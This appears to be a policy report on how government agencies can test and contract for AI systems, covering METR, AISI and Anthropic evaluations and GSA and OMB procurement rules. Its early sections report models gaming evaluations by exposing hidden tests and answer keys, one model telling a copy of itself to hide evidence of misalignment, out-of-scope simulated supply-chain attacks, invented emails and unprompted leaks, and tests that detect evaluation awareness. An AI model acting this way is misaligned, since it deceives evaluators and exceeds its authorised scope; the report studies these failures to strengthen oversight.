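A model's bad behavior can also spoil tests that have nothing to do with alignment. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the standard set of software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than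 by any other public model it had run with the same basic tools.

The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

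Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is 24 times as long as the lowest.

An agency that wants software written within its rules should pay most attention to the lowest figure, because it can't use work that breaks them. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by ignoring the rules has more reason to look at the higher figures. But even for that purpose the 270-hour figure is doubtful, since finding the answer key doesn't show that a model could have done the work. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the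 state of the art.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had noticed them and told METR about incidents during internal use. METR reasoned that a company that catches clumsy misbehavior would probably catch worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

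This makes a falling rate of misbehavior hard to interpret, because it might mean that training worked or that the model hides its faults better. METR, whose post OpenAI had the right to review and approve, says that a traditional test before release can't determine which is true and that assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems. With a fault like invented income figures, it is much more likely that training worked, and the agency can confirm this by comparing the forms with the pay slips. It may have no similar records for checking an agent that works unsupervised on a network.

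### What the tests do catch

Common failures are easy to find, even with imperfect tests. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported on a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had tested before release. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) on targets outside the scope it had been given, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

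At a rate of 29.2 percent, ten independent runs have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one such attack. At 6.3 percent, fifty runs have a 96 percent chance. An assessor doesn't need a huge budget to find problems this common.

The test ran in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, so 29.2 percent is not the rate an agency should expect in use. The increase from one model to the next does not measure willingness alone, because completing an attack also takes skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded. The result does establish that GPT-6 Astra can go well beyond its instructions without any prompting, which is a good reason to test its limits before giving it access to a real network.

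Tests like these can change expensive decisions. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI could act on the failures its testers saw without knowing the exact failure rate. If they had seen none, the tests would only have put an upper bound on that rate. The decision doesn't give agencies a standard they could adopt, though, because OpenAI tested its own model and decided for itself how bad the results had to be to stop the release.

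Developers can also use tests to repair a model. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging for faults that somebody has already identified and can measure, but it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to target. A model may also learn only to pass the particular test, much as a vendor could tune the document assistant to the 2,000 forms, so assessors should keep some tests out of the repair process.

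Automation also helps with the search for unknown faults. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched twenty auditor models at once, pooled their findings, had a model suggest twenty new directions, and repeated this about fifty times. This produced around 1,000 investigations, far more than a human team could do in the weeks before a release. Anthropic confirmed that the model reliably refused direct requests for help with making controlled substances, but found that it sometimes complied when the same request used molecular formulas or the format of an advanced exam question.

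A fixed list of questions might have missed those variants. But a search that follows up its successes doesn't produce a random sample, so it can show that a fault exists without showing how often customers will run into it.

For most agencies, the most useful alignment tests concern mundane behavior. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 computer tasks that were impossible as stated. When told to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote one from made-up information and sent it. It worked around obstacles like this more than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged it. Inventing an income figure when a pay slip is missing is nearly the same fault. The benefits agency could test for it in an afternoon by removing the pay slips from 500 old applications. If the assistant made up figures on 5 percent of them, the agency would find about 25 cases.

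Test results can also lead a developer to recommend limits on how a model is used. In some simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked confidential material to regulators or the press after finding signs that its organization was concealing serious harm. Anthropic recommends against using the model where it has both powerful tools and information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of high-stakes wrongdoing. Inspectors general and fraud investigators routinely handle such information, so this recommendation may matter more to them than the model's average scores.

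### Why agencies lack a pass mark

The target of 98 percent accuracy works because the agency has an accepted way to measure accuracy and can decide how many errors it will tolerate. For alignment, the agency usually has no accepted measure and no way to decide how many failures it will tolerate.

All five agencies had trouble choosing suitable test methods, both before and after awarding a contract. One reason is the lack of universal AI tests, which NIST officials, speaking to GAO, attributed to the variety and complexity of AI services. The problem is probably worse for alignment, because the behavior being tested depends heavily on the instructions, tools and data around the model.

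Research on audits of whole systems is in a similar state. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with auditing AI as part of a larger system. They compared these with practice in aerospace, where outside auditors follow an established standard and test for faults that arise only in whole systems. At most two of the 58 documents (fewer than 5 percent) referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. Together, the documents aimed to assess 33 qualities, from robustness to trust, and nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing without applying an existing one.

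An official who wants to copy an established audit will find many designs but little agreement about what counts as a good result. Some audits measured only the model but presented the result as a finding about the whole system.

The August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues can't show how much practice has improved since its searches ended in November 2024. The searches also drew mainly on academic databases and left out the texts of international standards. Fewer than 30 percent of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, and the review covered many kinds of audit besides alignment testing. Still, it does explain why an official can't simply look up a recognized test.

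Even a perfect test would leave the agency to decide how much misbehavior is acceptable. It might tolerate an invented income figure on one in 500 applications with missing pay slips, if caseworkers catch most of the errors. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than that, it would need about 1,500 trials without an invented figure, which is practical. But most officials would say the assistant must never open other families' files without a reason, and no number of trials can show that it never will.

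Developers struggle with thresholds as well. thezvi argues that if a model passes every test for some property, one should either accept that it has the property or admit that the tests weren't good enough. He accuses Anthropic of doing neither and proceeding on "vibes". This is a little harsh, because Anthropic openly says that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the preset limits on tests of AI research ability, and that the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey instead. Expert judgment is often better than a bad threshold, but an agency can't check a developer's impressions or apply them to a different system.

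### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a way around some of these problems. If assessors could see that a model had recognized that it was being tested, or prevent that recognition, they could correct for evaluation awareness.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Researchers gave the model pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI simply having a conversation.
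2. They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state that roughly represents "this is a test".
3. They ran alignment tests while weakening that direction.
4. As a control, they did the same with directions that should be irrelevant, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

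One of the four test-related directions, the one from the testing and conversation prompts, had a clear effect. The model mentioned being tested less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions. Its rate of misaligned behavior rose above the normal rate of Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three other tests, which gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero throughout.

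This is decent evidence against the worst case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 behaves well only because it recognizes the test. The ordinary tests seem to have made the model look only somewhat better than it is.

However, weakening the direction didn't remove the model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic checked the blackmail test with a tool that translates activations into words, it still fairly often found apparent signs of this awareness, even when the model no longer mentioned the test. The near-zero result could therefore still be partly due to awareness. The increase in misuse is ambiguous too, because considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects bad requests in real use. If so, weakening the direction partly disabled a safeguard, and the unmodified model would behave better in use than the experiment implies.

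Other internal detectors have weaknesses too. Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Few outside assessors can look at a model's internals. For now, interpretability is most valuable as a check on behavioral tests. Assessors can use it to show that a good score is less trustworthy than it looks, but they can't yet use it to certify that a model has no hidden aims.

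### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Aviation and other industries with serious hazards have long used safety cases. They are attractive for AI because the conclusion doesn't have to depend on a single test.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to a safety case. The first of its claims about the model concerns what one should expect given earlier models and the way Anthropic trained this one. METR (2026), which reviewed the report from outside, sets out the next three:

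- Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence that the model has dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
- Limits on its ability to reason secretly and carry out complex long-term plans make ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring are in place.

The absence of evidence for dangerous goals counts for little unless the model is also unable to hide them, so the argument needs both claims. The claim about limited planning is a backup that could hold even if the model did have hidden goals, as long as the safeguards work.

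Anthropic supports its claim that the model can't hide its goals partly by pointing to the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That argument will no longer hold once developers remove this limitation, which they are working hard to do. A later model could get the same clean test results and deserve less confidence, because it would be better at producing them on purpose.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author chooses which hazards to address. Anthropic's report is meant to cover only sabotage, so it can't help a benefits agency judge whether a model will invent income figures. A neat argument can also distract readers from a hazard that nobody listed. A reviewer has to check the argument and look for omissions, which takes more skill than comparing a score with a threshold.

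For a narrow system, the agency could write its own small safety case that depends very little on alignment tests. To show that the assistant won't read other families' files, the agency can give it access to one application at a time and have a security tester try to get around the restriction. The safety case then relies on the assistant's permissions, which testers know how to check, rather than on what the assistant tends to do.

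The agency can argue that invented figures won't reach the records if it keeps the assistant from writing to the database and has caseworkers check each figure against the pay slip. It should also test the caseworkers by planting invented figures and counting how many they catch. If the assistant invents figures on 2 percent of applications with missing pay slips and caseworkers catch nine in ten, about 0.2 percent of those applications will have a false income on record.

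This approach works less well for an agent that needs broad access to do its job. An assistant that investigates fraud across thousands of case files can't be confined to one of them, and no caseworker can review everything it read. The case for its safety then depends mostly on how it tends to behave when nobody is watching.

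## How contract terms help or block assessment

An agency can run tests like these only if its contract allows them. The benefits agency could design a good test for invented income figures and then find that its contract does not require the vendor to supply a test copy of the document assistant, announce a new model, or keep the old model running while the agency checks the new one. These requirements are easiest to get before the award, when the vendor still wants the contract.

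### The terms an assessment needs

For the document assistant, the agency would want at least the following:

- a test before award, on forms the bidders haven't seen, that counts toward the choice of vendor
- a right to repeat the test after award on the version in use, with an outside assessor if the agency wants one
- access to whatever the claim requires, such as the vendor's log of past errors
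- notice before any material change, including new instructions or tools that leave the model's name the same
- an overlap, in which the old and new versions both run so that the agency can compare them before it has to switch
- records of which version handled each form and what it did
- "flow-down", which means that the vendor passes its duties on to the company that developed the model
- a right to stop using the assistant, and some remedy if it fails

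Several of these terms are nearly useless on their own. If the vendor announces a new model but the agency can't try it until it replaces the old one, the agency learns only that its test results will soon be out of date. If both versions run side by side for a month but the contract doesn't allow testing, caseworkers can at best form an impression of how the two compare.

A right to test is also of little use without defined requirements to test against. GAO found that the Maven program began without defined requirements. No test result could therefore have shown whether the system met them. The same was true of GSA's maintenance chatbot, which no one had requested. FEMA knew what it wanted to improve, but it was using an existing contract that did not allow for testing.

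Few contracting officers know enough about AI to draft all these terms themselves. Specialists can write them once in a standard clause, but any gap in the clause then appears in every contract that uses it.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA wrote such a clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered every purchase of AI capabilities. Industry criticized it heavily, especially its ban on AI components made or controlled by non-US entities (Mondaq, 2026). GSA dropped the ban and limited the clause to large language models. It published this second draft on June 17 with *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) and invited comments until August 3. It issued the final version on September 28, to take effect on October 19.

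Objections to the June wording quote it at length, particularly the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition is an association of companies that sell to the government. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe the final version. The table compares the three. In the table, "decommissioning" means taking the system out of service.

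| Term | March draft | June draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between versions | Reasonable effort to give access to the new model for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor) before the old one goes | Reasonable efforts on changes of model version | Best efforts to give access to the successor when an outside provider retires a model |
| Notice of planned changes | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days, or five business days after the provider's own notice if the provider retires a model |
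| Notice that a change has made the system worse | 7 days after the contractor identifies it | 7 days | 7 days |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Factual accuracy | Commercial efforts to ensure that the system is truthful | The model "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts to make it prioritize accuracy |
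| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

Most rows changed in contractors' favor between March and October, but the suspension row changed in the government's favor. The change in the first row matters most to an assessor.

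### The overlap between old and new versions

The March draft came closest to providing an overlap between the old model and its successor. It required a contractor to use reasonable effort to give the government access to the successor and all its documentation for a minimum evaluation period before discontinuing or replacing a model.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and 15 calendar days contain about 11. If a full assessment of the document assistant takes 18 working days and a rerun of the old tests takes eight, the agency would have just enough time for the full assessment in 30 days and for the rerun in 15. It would need an assessor already under contract, because hiring one would probably use up the time.

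The draft didn't define "major" or "minor", and developers choose their own version numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 sounds like a minor update, yet AISI found that it could recognize tests far more often than two earlier Claude models. An agency that relied on the version number would have had 15 days to examine the model, even though its good behavior in tests had become harder to trust.

The March draft also let the agency and vendor revise the change-management terms in each order. An agency could have asked for a 60-day overlap, but it could also have lost the overlap in negotiation if the vendor wanted none.

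These fixed periods may have been removed. Legal 500 describes a duty to make best efforts to provide access to the successor model when a third-party provider retires the old one, but mentions no minimum number of days. An agency can plan a test much more easily around a fixed 30 days than around a promise of "best efforts", even though that phrase sounds stricter than "reasonable effort".

GSA had a decent reason to soften the term. Most vendors rent their models from a developer. If the developer switches off a model with two weeks' notice, the vendor can't supply a 30-day overlap, even if its contract requires one. The final clause therefore treats a developer's decision to retire a model differently from other material changes. The vendor has to tell the agency within five business days, and the time left for testing depends on how much notice the developer gave. With 60 days' notice,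 the agency would have more than seven weeks. With two weeks' notice, it would have about one week, which is less than the eight working days it needs for a rerun.

An agency can recover some of this time through the terms of its own order. It could accept only models whose developers promise a long notice period before retirement, or require the vendor to keep a tested open-weight model ready as a fallback. Either term would narrow the choice of models, which is probably acceptable for a system that reads benefit applications but less so for a general chatbot.

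The other notice period, for changes that make the system worse, starts only when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose the document assistant reads 5,000 forms a week and an update doubles its error rate from 1.5 to 3 percent, adding 75 misread forms a week. If the contractor takes four weeks to notice and another week to tell the agency, it has complied with the clause, but the agency has 375 extra misread forms. A contractor that rarely tests its product would take longer to notice and still comply, so the agency has to keep running its own checks.

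### What the government may test

The March draft let the government use its own benchmarks to run automated assessments of the system at any time, as deployed for government users. Contractors had to provide tools and interfaces for this. The benchmarks counted as government data, and the government did not have to disclose them, which fits OMB's rule that vendors shouldn't see an agency's test data. These testing rights would have let the benefits agency rerun its 2,000 forms after every update.

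In the final clause, the government keeps the right to run automated assessments, which FedScoop quotes as covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The last item is broad enough to include the error rate on scanned pay slips. Critics have worried about "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. An assessor would have the same trouble, since two testers could disagree about whether the same answer was ideological.

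Automated assessment consists mostly of querying the assistant, so it can measure the assistant's mistakes but can't show whether the vendor knew about them before the sale.

The clause also requires a summary of the steps a system records when it reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The agency can get the summary through an audit trail that its own software can read. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. It might show that the document assistant looked for a pay slip, found none and filled in the income field anyway. The March draft had required more, including the reasons for sending a request to a particular model and relevant excerpts from the sources the system used.

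Assessors who test the live system examine the right version with the right settings, but if the assistant can write to the case database, 500 made-up applications could end up among real families' records. To avoid this, the agency would need a separate copy with the same settings. The March draft mentioned only the production system, so it would help for an agency to request a test copy in its order.

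The testing rights also begin only once a contract exists. To test before award, the agency has to rely on OMB's instruction to test proposed solutions where practicable, and it has to write the test into the solicitation.

### Whether an outside assessor can use these rights

The testing rights belong to the government. Neither Legal 500 nor FedScoop mentions any duty for the agency or the contractor to use an independent assessor.

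The March draft allowed an agency to bring in an independent assessor, because it let authorized government contractors use the AI system, and those would naturally include a testing firm. But it also barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. Read literally, that rule could have stopped an agency from showing the vendor's test reports to the assessor it had hired to check them. An agency can avoid the problem by naming its assessor in the order as someone who may see confidential material.

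Rules that protect government data can also hinder assessment. The June draft required automated controls to keep the contractor's staff and third parties from viewing government data during normal operations. It also required logs that tracked processing without displaying the data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that the draft didn't address whether people could still review outputs for safety or accuracy, even at the government's request. Assessors need access to the data because, for example, they can't tell whether an income figure is wrong without seeing the form it came from.

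The final clause is more flexible and lets hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar providers see government data, though "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, as FedScoop reports. It is unclear whether an assessor counts as a similar provider. Data generally must stay on agreed premises or within cloud services authorized by FedRAMP, the government's security program for such services, unless the contracting officer consents in writing. An agency that wants an assessor to examine real applications should get this consent before the assessor starts. Removing names from the forms would reduce the risk to families, but the assessor might miss errors in the name field.

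Vendors can also supply independent evidence. Contractors must vet the subcontractors that handle government data, and Legal 500 notes that they may use audit and certification materials to show that they did so. They may also use a subcontractor's own attestation. Vendors will usually choose an attestation over an independent audit because it costs less. Existing certificates also tend to concern security, so even a good one would provide no evidence about invented income figures.

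### When the vendor doesn't control the model

Three companies may be behind the document assistant: one that developed the model, one that hosts it, and the vendor that built the software around it. The agency has a contract only with the vendor. Flow-down is supposed to extend the contract's requirements to the other two companies, and it was probably the hardest part of the clause to get right.

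The June draft set separate duties for each role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties reached companies that might not be party to the main contract. A vendor could show that it had done its part by passing on the terms or by getting a signed attestation from each company.

The Coalition argued that neither would work. Major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't issue attestations to customers for individual contracts. A vendor often learns of a model change only if the developer publishes release notes. The vendor can document its own instructions and sample its own outputs, but it has no access to the model's training data or the developer's internal tests. The Coalition asked GSA to accept published certifications and to excuse vendors when a developer refused to cooperate.

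The Coalition speaks for companies that would bear these costs, so it is likely to stress the difficulties, but on this point it is mostly right. A small vendor that buys a tiny share of a developer's output cannot force the developer to give notice. If GSA had insisted, some vendors would have signed anyway, with no way to ensure they could keep the promise.

The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC (2026)). Such a developer may not know who is using its model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data,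 not the model's authorship".

GSA largely adopted that principle. The final clause flows down to subcontractors that handle government data while doing AI work. Vendors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. This exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public.

For the document assistant, the result depends on who runs the model. If the developer hosts it, the developer handles families' applications, and the flow-down duties should apply to it. If the vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never sees the applications and has no duties under the contract. The loss is limited, because the developer can't secretly change a copy on the vendor's servers. But the developer still has the records of how it trained and tested the model, and the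 contract gives an assessor no way to get them. The principle works better for privacy and change notices than for questions about a model's origins.

The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that accept, so that contractors could choose from the list without negotiating. This would move work from the Coalition's members to GSA, which presumably explains some of its appeal to them, but it is a good idea because GSA has far more bargaining power than a small vendor. If GSA obtained a promise of 60 days' notice before a model's retirement, every agency using that model would benefit.

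### Accuracy, suspension and liability

The June draft's requirement that a model "must be truthful" would have been nearly useless as a test. Every current language model makes factual errors, as the Coalition noted, so an assessor could easily have found any of them in breach. Such a finding would not help an agency decide which product to buy. The Coalition also considered the requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan" tools too subjective to test.

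In the final clause, GSA replaced most of this with a duty to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. According to FedScoop, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and thought the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the earlier requirement had been.

A "reasonable efforts" standard is fairer to vendors, but it also gives an assessor no pass mark. A vendor could work conscientiously, deliver an assistant that gets 6 percent of forms wrong, and still meet this part of the clause. The agency has to put its 98 percent target in the order, along with how it will sample the forms and what counts as a mistake. An assistant that misses the target in testing would then fail to meet the contract's requirements.

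The government can now suspend use of a system at any time. Under the first two drafts, it could suspend use until the contractor had dealt with the system's performance issues. The broader power makes imperfect evidence more useful, because an official who sees a worrying result doesn't have to prove a breach before acting. It could also be abused, since an agency could suspend a system for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

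Financial liability is a weaker protection. The March draft made contractors liable for reasonable decommissioning costs, without a cap, if an agency terminated the contract for cause for noncompliance with the principles of truthfulness and neutrality. In June, GSA added a cap but left the percentage for each contracting officer to fill in. It also added a requirement that agencies give contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition objected that bidders couldn't price a risk of unknown size and asked GSA for a standard cap.

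GSA capped the vendor's liability for removal and transition costs at 25 percent of the affected order's value. Suppose a benefits agency's order for an AI assistant is worth $400,000, and removing the assistant and moving the work elsewhere costs $150,000. The vendor would owe at most $100,000. The agency would pay the rest, and families would still have waited for their money. A known cap does help small vendors bid, which matters if the agency wants to compare offers.

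### Documents in place of tests

When an agency can't test something, it can ask the vendor for documents. OMB's December 2025 memorandum on large language models, M-26-04, describes a minimum set of documents and an enhanced set for agencies that need more detail. The minimum set includes the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model or system card. The enhanced set adds information about how the developer trained and evaluated the model.

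Both sets rely on information from the vendor. A system card can be very informative about a model's faults, as Anthropic's was for Claude Opus 4.6, but the developer decides what goes into it. Even with every document on both lists, the benefits agency might still not know how often its assistant misreads a pay slip.

The GSA drafts took a similar approach. The March draft entitled the government to existing commercial documents about a system's known biases, limitations and performance, and about the methods the contractor had used to test it for bias. Because this covered only existing documents, a vendor that had never tested its product for a fault would have had nothing to hand over. Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft also exempted trade secrets. The final clause still requires contractors to explain on request how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles",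 even though GSA removed the list of those principles.

Documents are most useful for deciding what to test. In an hour of reading, an official could find a warning like the one about invented emails, but someone still has to run the forms through the system to test it.

### Purchases the clause doesn't reach

The clause applies only to purchases by GSA or under GSA's contracts. An agency that awards its own contract has to write its own terms or borrow these.

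Even within GSA's purchases, the clause covers only products that process government data and have a language model as a "material feature". It expressly includes AI-enabled document tools, so the document assistant would qualify. The clause has no effect if the language model is only incidental to the product. This would probably exclude the chatbot that came with GSA's building-maintenance software, because GSA was buying the software to track repairs.

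Another exclusion, which could matter more, is that the clause generally doesn't apply when contractors use AI inside their own business and the government neither receives nor operates it. Suppose the benefits agency buys no software but hires a company to process applications, and the company's staff use a language model to read the forms. A wrong income figure would harm a family just as much as if the agency ran the model itself, but the agency might have no right to test the model, or even to know when it changed. The contracting officer can choose to apply the clause anyway, but would first have to think to ask how the company does the work.

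The exclusion has some justification. The Coalition had warned that, without a clear limit, the clause would cover every contractor whose employees use a chatbot to polish a report, and testing all of those tools would waste the time of scarce assessors. A better limit would depend on what the AI decides or influences. The clause could then exclude a contractor's internal tool for drafting memos but would cover one that fills in benefit records.

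Existing contracts are a further gap. The final clause is a "class deviation", a change that GSA makes to its own buying rules before formal rulemaking. New solicitations must include it, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to contracts already in force. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the general rule that officers may add such changes to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration". In contract law, this means the vendor should get something in return, such as money or an extension. A program in FEMA's position that was using a GSA contract could therefore try to add testing rights later, but it might have to compensate the vendor.

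GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog, the Federal Supply Schedule, through a separate revision on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Older schedule contracts would then need a mass modification.

The terms may change again. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the permanent regulations. Writing it into the regulations requires another round of public comment, which vendors will probably use to seek further relief. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, already sees "several areas that could hamper technology companies" in the final version. Agencies could use the same round to ask for the return of a fixed overlap period or for an explicit right to bring in an outside assessor, ideally with an example of a test they were unable to run.

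## How officials decide on deployment without full assurance

Good contract terms let the benefits agency collect evidence, but that evidence will still have gaps when an official decides whether to switch on the document assistant. Perhaps nobody has tested it on handwritten forms, or the vendor has changed the model since the last test. The official has seven main options.

| Option | What it assumes about the missing evidence | When it goes wrong |
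|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It would probably be bad, or a mistake would cost too much to risk | The current process is worse than the assistant |
| Wait | Someone will produce it soon, and it will still describe the product | The vendor replaces the model before the test ends |
| Run a pilot | Any serious fault will appear in a short, small trial | The fault is rare or seasonal |
| Restrict the use | The gaps concern uses that the agency can rule out | Staff ignore the limits |
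| Add human review | People will catch the mistakes that testers missed | Reviewers get used to approving everything |
| Waive the requirement | Getting it would do more harm than going without | Nobody looks at the waiver again |
| Accept the vendor's documents | The vendor looked for the right faults and reported them honestly | The vendor never tested on forms like the agency's |

An official can combine several of these. The agency could start with typed forms only, have caseworkers check every income figure, and decide after three months whether to continue.

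A pilot will probably reveal common faults, but because it is small, it can easily miss rare ones. It can also attract unusual applicants. If participation is voluntary, people who type their forms may be more willing to take part than those who write by hand, which would make the results look too good.

Human review takes more staff time than it first appears to. If the agency receives 5,000 forms a week and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes about 167 hours a week, the work of about four full-time caseworkers. Managers who bought the assistant to save labor will want to cut that time, and the official can't assume that a quicker check catches as many errors.

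Officials who rely on the vendor's documents first need a right to see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that only 5.3 percent of provisions addressed transparency and 2.4 percent addressed fairness and accountability. It proposes that states require a fact sheet from every AI vendor before awarding or renewing a contract. The fact sheets would help officials compare products, though vendors would still be describing their own work.

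### The federal rules for high-impact AI

US agencies have less freedom to choose when AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for such decisions. Having a caseworker approve each decision doesn't automatically take a system out of this category. The main requirements are:

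- **Testing:** Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks.
- **Impact assessment:** The agency must document the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule reassessments.
- **Monitoring:** After deployment, the agency must look for harm, worse performance and changes in the system or its use.
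- **People:** The agency must train operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer review and appeals where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that can't see a vendor's code, model or data still has to test the system. It can query the system and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method conflicts with the advice in OMB's companion memorandum to keep test data away from vendors. The benefits agency could reduce the problem by sending the vendor one batch of old forms and keeping another batch secret for its own test.

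The impact assessment needs an independent reviewer, but this only has to be someone who works for the agency and did not take part in developing the system. No outside assessor is required. The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps in the assessment and has no duty to rerun the tests. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who can sign despite them.

M-25-21 encourages agencies to assign risk acceptance to officials accountable for the mission's outcome. The head of a benefits program would have to answer for both wrong payments and late ones, which is a good reason to let that person decide. But the same person may have asked for the assistant, and an internal reviewer who reports to the program head would then be in the awkward position of evaluating something their boss requested.

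The memorandum also sets no pass mark. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing at "an appropriate level", but they decide for themselves what is appropriate. Two agencies could get the same test results from the same product and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

Two exceptions let agencies deploy AI without meeting all the minimum practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. Where possible, people must be able to opt in or out of the pilot, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after determining in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate waiver decisions, and must report each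 waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

That list of reasons doesn't include a shortage of assessors, though an agency might argue that waiting for an assessor would impede critical operations. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices, and M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

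### What agencies reported in 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the practices or stop using non-compliant high-impact AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and reported a mixed record in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

VA filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of federal standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring plans were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review.

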